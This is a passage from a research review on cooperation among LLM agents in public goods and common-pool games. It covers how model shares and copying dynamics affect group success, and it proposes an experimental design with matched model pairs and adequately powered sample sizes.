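| 6 | 50% | Qwen 66%, Luna 26%, Gemini 7% | 28% | 13.3 | 75% | 14.6 |
| 6 | 90% | Qwen 47%, Luna 29%, Gemini 23% | 47% | 10.6 | 76% | 12.0 |
| 30 | 10% | Qwen 100% | 0% | 19.5 | 76% | 17.0 |
| 30 | 50% | Gemini 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 75% | 14.6 |
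| 30 | 90% | Gemini 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 76% | 12.0 |

These success rates are weighted averages for single-model groups. The 47% comes from a population that spends almost half its time running Qwen, which never reaches the target on its own, and most of the rest running Luna and Gemini, which reach it 80% and 100% of the time at that risk. Mixed groups during a takeover could do better or worse.

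Qwen wins when the population is a single group because it contributed less than its partner, on average, in all four of its pairings. In a population of 30, those lower contributions ruin Qwen's own groups but leave most Gemini groups unaffected. The winner changes from Qwen to Gemini when the population reaches seven agents at 90% risk and eight agents at 50% risk.

Missing the target matters much less at a 10% risk. At that risk, copying produces groups that almost never reach the target but earn 19.5 units per agent, more than a randomly chosen model would. Agents would average 36 units if they all contributed nothing, but none of the five models does that at this risk, and agents can only copy one of those five.

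Grok almost disappears at every risk level and population size in the table. In all 12 combinations of model and risk, a single agent of another model earned more than its five Grok groupmates. At a 90% risk, a lone Luna agent averaged 30.6 units, while the Grok agents in its group averaged 5.8. Users would therefore drop Grok fastest, even though it was the model that most reliably got Qwen groups to the target.

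Claude also contributes more than its share, but it can spread among Qwen agents if the population is large enough. At a 90% risk, a lone Claude agent earns 4.7 units and its five Qwen groupmates earn 5.9 each, because Claude sometimes gets the group to the target. Qwen agents in groups without a Claude agent earn only 2.2. In a population of 30, the average Qwen agent earns 2.8, so Claude earns less than its groupmates but more than the average Qwen agent. Claude takes over the population 87% of the time, and a Gemini newcomer then displaces it 90% of the time by contributing exactly enough. A lone Gemini agent among 29 Qwen agents takes over only 7% of the time. Gemini may therefore come to dominate by replacing a more generous model that has already displaced Qwen.

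### How much the winners depend on the set-up

Sampling error probably didn't change which model won. Huynh and colleagues resampled their games 1,000 times, and each winner in the table still came first in at least 93% of the resamples. The success rates are less certain, and the 47% rate has a range of 37% to 61%.

The strength of copying makes a larger difference. If users respond ten times as strongly to payoff gaps, the one-group population at 90% risk reaches the target 1% of the time instead of 47%. If they respond a tenth as strongly, no model's weight in a one-group population exceeds 34%, and Luna narrowly leads at moderate and high risk. Gemini still leads in the larger population at those risks.

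The winner also depends on which models are included. Without Qwen, Luna wins the one-group population at every risk level, and the success rate at 50% risk is 85%. So most of the damage from copying within one group comes from including one model, Qwen, that reliably misses the target. Without Gemini, Luna wins the larger population at moderate and high risk.

All the payoffs also come from the original prompt. Without the equal-split hints, Qwen agents overpaid among themselves, and if they did the same in mixed groups, they would probably earn less than almost any partner. The finding that a population larger than one group protects the group's success seems more reliable than the finding that Gemini benefits from it, because the first follows from how rarely most agents meet the one that skips its payment.

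### Strategies that spread among hundreds of users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users copy instructions as well as models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in words and then turned them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for a "Selfish" one. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, or 9,216 in total across the three models.

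The strategies played three 20-round games: a linear public goods game with a doubled pot, a target game that needed half the group to contribute in each round, and a common-pool resource game. Players chose between two actions and saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round.

Willis and colleagues first mixed Collective and Selfish strategies from a single model in groups of four to 256. The model's share therefore stayed at 100% while the mix of instructions changed. In the linear game, welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%. Gemini groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish, while all-Selfish GPT groups did almost as badly as possible.

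The researchers then simulated 512 users over 2,000 generations, in 100 runs per condition. In each generation, every user played at least four games in random groups. Each user also looked at one other user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. Occasional random changes kept some variety. The table shows the results for the last 100 generations, with welfare scaled from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

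| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Linear | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Target | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Target | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

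In the linear game with groups of 64, the strategies that spread furthest were therefore the ones that do worst when they play only each other. Gemini's Selfish strategies, which sustain cooperation among themselves, reached only 16% of users. The 23% welfare in the large target groups does not indicate partial success, since a group of 64 in which nobody contributes would score 24% on this scale.

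Huynh and colleagues calculated that larger populations helped when groups stayed at six members and only the number of groups grew. Willis and colleagues found that larger groups hurt when the population stayed at 512. These results are compatible because one concerns population size and the other group size. In the linear game, enlarging the group also reduces the return on a contribution. Because the pot is always doubled, a contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64.

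Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation survives in small groups because some of them happen to contain only Collective users, who earn high payoffs. By the earlier calculation, these groups aren't enough to sustain cooperation in a linear game if Collective users contribute unconditionally, because contributors lose more by being exploited in other groups than they gain in these. They can be enough if Collective users stop contributing when others don't contribute.

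Suppose cooperators contribute in the first round and continue only as long as everyone else did, which is close to what Gemini's Collective strategies do in the linear game. A cooperator in a mixed group loses half a unit in the first round, compared with free-riding, and nothing after that. If all four members are cooperators, each gains a unit in every one of the remaining 19 rounds. With a fraction $q$ of cooperators in a large population, they earn more on average when

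$$19\,q^3 > 0.5, \qquad \text{that is, when } q > 0.30$$

In a group of 64, all 63 others must be cooperators and the first-round loss is 0.97 units, so $q$ must exceed 0.95. A strategy has to pass a far higher tipping point to spread in large groups, even though one free-rider has the same effect on a group of either size.

Payoff gaps affect copying much less in Willis and colleagues' simulation than in Huynh and colleagues' main setting. Willis and colleagues scaled payoffs from 0 to 1, so the largest possible gap gives only a 73% chance of copying. In Huynh and colleagues' setting, a gap of one unit out of 40 gives the same chance. Willis and colleagues report that outcomes depend on how strongly payoff gaps affect copying, although larger groups remain riskier. They present their results as indications of risk, not forecasts, because real users have brand loyalties and switching costs.

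### Copying whole groups

Cooperation has held up better under selection in two-player games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that models' cooperative bias persisted in a population of 12 playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and noted the apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues' results. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the same game on networks, and their prompts replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted, but its stability depended heavily on the network's shape. A player with one partner can stop cooperating with a defector without punishing anyone else, but a contributor to a public good can't. A network can also keep agents with similar prompts next to each other, which would raise $r$.

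When a model writes the next generation's strategies, the results may reflect its writing habits instead of which strategies earned more. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem with an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the top half of agents survived each generation and advised their replacements. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, but both changes might have happened without selection. The market study therefore includes a condition with no selection. The calculations by Huynh and colleagues and by Willis and colleagues largely avoid the problem, because newcomers are drawn evenly from a fixed list of models or attitudes.

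Selection can also act on whole groups. In the first grouping of the eight-agent example, the group with three contributors earns 700 points and the group of free-riders earns 400. If the second group copied the first seat by seat, the number of contributors would rise from three to six of the eight agents. There would be no contributors if all eight agents instead copied the highest individual earner, who is a free-rider.

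*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of selection. According to Huynh and colleagues, prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. This is the direction the example predicts, but group selection only has this effect if the groups still differ when they are compared. If the three contributors copy their free-riding groupmate first, both groups earn 400 points and group selection can't favour either one.

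## How can the effect of the share be told apart from the effect of the models chosen?

Each time Li and Shirado replaced a GPT-4o agent with an o1 agent, they lowered the group's average inclination to contribute and also changed how uniform the group was. If uniformity itself affects contributions, an operator gains something by using one model for every agent, but if only the average inclination matters, mixing two models that are equally inclined to contribute does no harm.

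### Why two unlike models can't settle it

One measure of uniformity is the chance that two randomly picked members run the same model. The table shows this chance for a group of four, along with the average contribution out of 100 points if no member reacts to anything. It gives that average for two pairs of models: an unequal pair that give 90 and 20 on their own, and an equal pair that both give 60.

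| Seats: A / B | Average, unlike pair | Average, equal pair | Chance that two members match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 90 | 60 | 100% |
| 3 / 1 | 72.5 | 60 | 50% |
| 2 / 2 | 55 | 60 | 33% |
| 1 / 3 | 37.5 | 60 | 50% |
| 0 / 4 | 20 | 60 | 100% |

The effect of inclination changes in a straight line with the share and the effect of uniformity follows a U, but conditional contributors also bend the curve. The difference that remains after subtracting the additive benchmark may therefore not be due to uniformity. In the earlier example with the weaker response, group averages fell 19, 20 and 12 percentage points below the line when free-riders held one, two and three seats. Suppose instead that nobody reacts to anyone's contributions, but mixing itself lowers a group's average by 28 points times the chance that two members run different models. The shortfalls for the same three groups are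 then 14, 19 and 14 points. An experiment would have to measure group averages very precisely to tell these two explanations apart.

Using two models that give the same amount, $c$, in single-model groups avoids the problem. Instances of either model settle at $c$ when the others give $c$, so a mixed group in which everyone gives $c$ should stay there, however strongly each model responds to the others. For example, a model with $a=0.1$ and $s=0.8$ and a model with $a=0.4$ and $s=0.2$ both settle at half the endowment, alone or in any mix. If mixed groups still contribute less than both single-model groups, the cause must be something about the combination, such as the models interpreting announcements in incompatible ways.

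Matching models on their average contributions is not quite enough to isolate the effect of the share. In Huynh and colleagues' target game, Gemini and Luna contributed almost the same amount in single-model groups whenever there was some risk. But beside five scripted partners who always gave 4, Gemini contributed 10.9 units and Luna 4.5. Beside partners who gave nothing, they contributed 13.8 and 8.5. The two models also differ in when they skip the last contribution. A researcher should therefore match models round by round and check that they respond alike to the same scripted partners.

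Bin Tareaf's results suggest Mistral 7B and Phi-3 mini as a candidate pair for a linear game, because their contributions differed by no more than 1% of the endowment in both the first and the last round. Nobody seems to have published a study that varies the shares of these two models in a group.

### What counts as the same model?

"Same model" can mean the same weights, the same weights and prompt, or the same weights, prompt and history, so researchers have to specify which of these they vary. A company might run one model as a buyer, a scheduler and a cost controller, each with its own prompt, and those agents could behave less alike than two different models given identical instructions. Researchers can use a matched pair of models to change the weights while keeping the level of contributions fixed, or they can keep the weights and change the prompts.

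Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, ran that opposite experiment with a shared fishery, where all agents in a group ran one model. Groups were all altruistic, all selfish or half and half. Altruistic agents started with a line such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones with a line such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Agents also had to eat a fixed amount each day, and a run ended when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved, so a group could fail by fishing too little or too much.

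Gupta and colleagues first tested simple rule-based agents with no language model. Altruistic groups lasted longest in a harsh lake, where fish regrow slowly, and mixed groups lasted longest in a rich one. They attribute the advantage of mixed groups to agents copying whoever was doing well, since a varied group gave them more to copy.

Language models reproduced only part of this. In the harsh lake, starting out altruistic helped groups running Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o, but groups running four smaller models collapsed early regardless of their prompts. In the rich lake, mixed groups were not consistently the best, and groups running smaller models often lasted longer with selfish prompts because altruistic groups sometimes starved. The language-model agents could read about each other's results but did not directly copy each other's strategies, which may be why variety helped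 them less.

The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time in the rich lake, and the starting mix explained 2%. In the harsh lake, the choice of model explained 6%, the starting mix 2%, and the interaction between the two another 11%. The weights therefore seem at first to matter more than the prompts.

But the prompts did not stay different for long, because every round each agent rewrote its personal strategy and voted on a community policy, and the winning policy went into everyone's next prompt. A group that began half selfish may have had little of that division left after a few votes, so the 2% measures only the effect of a mixed start. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, where the Collective and Selfish strategies were fixed code, the mix had a far larger effect, even among strategies written by one model.

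### Replacing agents with coin tosses

Another kind of control replaces some agents with players that run no model. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed 625 agents running a Llama 4 model on a grid, where each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours, to see whether they behaved like people in an earlier experiment. Some of those people may have chosen at random, so the researchers replaced 20% of the agents with players that cooperated or defected on a coin toss. They also tried other shares, up to 90%.

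Coin-tossers don't react to anything, so if the remaining agents behave differently when the share of coin-tossers changes, they are responding to the mix. They do seem to have done so. Agents repeated their previous choice 57.9% of the time with no coin-tossers, 63.3% when a fifth of the players tossed coins, and 65.0% when two-fifths did. Coin-tossers repeat their previous choice only half the time, so adding them should have lowered the average. If these figures cover all players, the Llama agents' own rate must have risen from 58% to 67% and then 75%.

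It isn't clear whether the agents settled on cooperating or defecting, and each of these shares appears to have had one run. The coin also changed the group's average tendency to cooperate. Llama agents cooperated about 29% of the time among themselves, so replacing a fifth of them with a fair coin, which cooperates 50% of the time, would raise cooperation to about 33% even if the other agents didn't react. A coin weighted to cooperate 29% of the time would avoid this. The study also used a game between pairs of neighbours, so the size of any effect may be different in a public goods game.

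### Other things that can look like an effect of the share

Huynh and colleagues gave each model a block of adjacent seats and kept it there for all ten games of a condition. Every model used every seat equally often over the whole experiment, but within a single comparison, the number of seats a model had and their position changed together. Two Qwen agents can sit in a group of six in 15 ways, and each condition used only one. Although all players choose at the same time, position could matter if a model is influenced more by the players listed first. Randomizing the seating order for every game removes the problem.

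Researchers have to measure what each model does on its own with the same prompt that they use for the sweep, because the prompt's language can change how models behave. In the three-player public goods game that Huynh and colleagues ran in two languages, cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% in all conditions but fell faster when the prompt was in Vietnamese. A change of language can also remove a difference between two models. In the fishing game that Curvo and colleagues ran, DeepSeek-V3 agents caught 119 tons each and GPT-4o agents caught 71 with English instructions, but they caught 86 and 87 with Japanese instructions. Curvo and colleagues give no spread for the Japanese figures, so the near-tie may be luck.

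When agents can talk, what one model writes becomes part of the other model's prompt. After DeepSeek-V3 agents had persuaded GPT-4o-mini to accept a catch limit, only its first catch still showed what it would do by itself. Running the game without discussion would show how much of the later change came from persuasion and how much from seeing the others' catches.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told their agents that the neighbours were human, and report that this substantially affected behaviour. In Long and Teplica's games, the model's name may have had its own effect. A prompt can state the share without naming the model, for example "two of the other three members run the same model as you".

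**Few runs.** Three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents kept the lake stocked in one run out of three. That result is compatible with almost any true success rate $p$. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the rate at which one or more successes in three would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which one or none would:

$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 1\%, \qquad (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 91\%$$

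Comparing two mixes takes many more runs. Suppose one mix succeeds 50% of the time and another 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each mix needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.5\times0.5 + 0.75\times0.25\bigr]}{(0.75-0.5)^2} \approx 55 \text{ groups}$$

The chance of detecting the effect is only about 22% with ten groups per mix and about 54% with 30. Counting agents instead of groups doesn't help, because members of a group react to the same events, so they are not independent observations.

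Comparing contributions takes fewer groups than comparing success rates because contributions contain more information. In Bin Tareaf's single-model groups, the standard deviation of final contributions between runs was at most a tenth of the endowment. If mixed groups vary as much, about 12 groups per mix are enough to detect that evenly split groups contribute 10% of the endowment less than the average of the two single-model ends. Detecting a difference of 5% of the endowment takes about 47 groups per mix.

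### A design that separates the mechanisms

The experiment could use a linear public goods game with four players, ten rounds and no communication. It needs three models. A and B contribute equally in single-model groups and respond alike to scripted partners, while C contributes much less. A and B form the matched pair, and A and C form the unmatched pair.

Each pair plays at every seat count, from no instances of A to four. The all-A groups serve both pairs, so there are nine different groups. Each plays under three conditions:

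- no information about who runs what;
- a true statement of how many other members run the agent's own model;
- a false statement of that number, drawn at random from the other possible numbers.

The players can't talk, so the false statements don't have to agree with each other. Every game draws a new seating order and one of ten wordings of the rules. Each wording is used equally often in every condition.

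Fifty groups for each of the 27 combinations make 1,350 games, about a third of the 3,950 that Huynh and colleagues ran across all their experiments.

In another set of games, one live agent plays with three partners whose moves come from a recording of an earlier game. The live agent reads the same kind of history as before, but its partners can't react to it. It gets no information about which model each player runs.

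| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| First-round contributions at each seat count, no information | Each model's inclination, before anyone has seen the others play |
| Each model's later contributions in mixed and single-model groups, unmatched pair, no information | Reactions to more or less generous partners |
| Even split and the two single-model groups, matched pair, no information | Mixing itself, acting through play |
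| True statement and no information, same seats | Being told the share |
| Different stated numbers, same seats | Belief about the share, with the real share held fixed |
| Live partners and a recording of similar partners | Partners' reactions to the agent's own moves |
| A and C each facing the same recording | Differences in how the models respond |
| Spread of first-round totals across wordings | Instances of one model making the same choice together |

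The first comparison also checks the experiment itself. Without information about the others, an agent can't know its group's make-up in round one, so average contributions must fall on the straight line, except for random variation. A clear bend in round one would mean that the seating or the wording differed between conditions.

Varying the number of copies that agents are told they have tests whether they count on those copies. If they do, contributions should jump in the first round once the stated number is high enough, even in groups where the agent has no copies. If contributions jump only when the stated number is true, and only in later rounds, that would suggest the jump comes from how the instances play together.

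Comparing live agents with recorded ones shows how much of a decline comes from agents reacting to each other. Suppose A's contributions fall by 30 points when it plays with live C agents and by 20 when it plays with recorded C agents from the same kind of group. Then roughly 20 points are A's response to what C does, and the other 10 come from C responding to A and A responding again.

A flat curve for A and B would show that mixing these two models does not lower contributions. More games with A and B would make that result more precise, but only more matched pairs of models could show whether it holds for other models.
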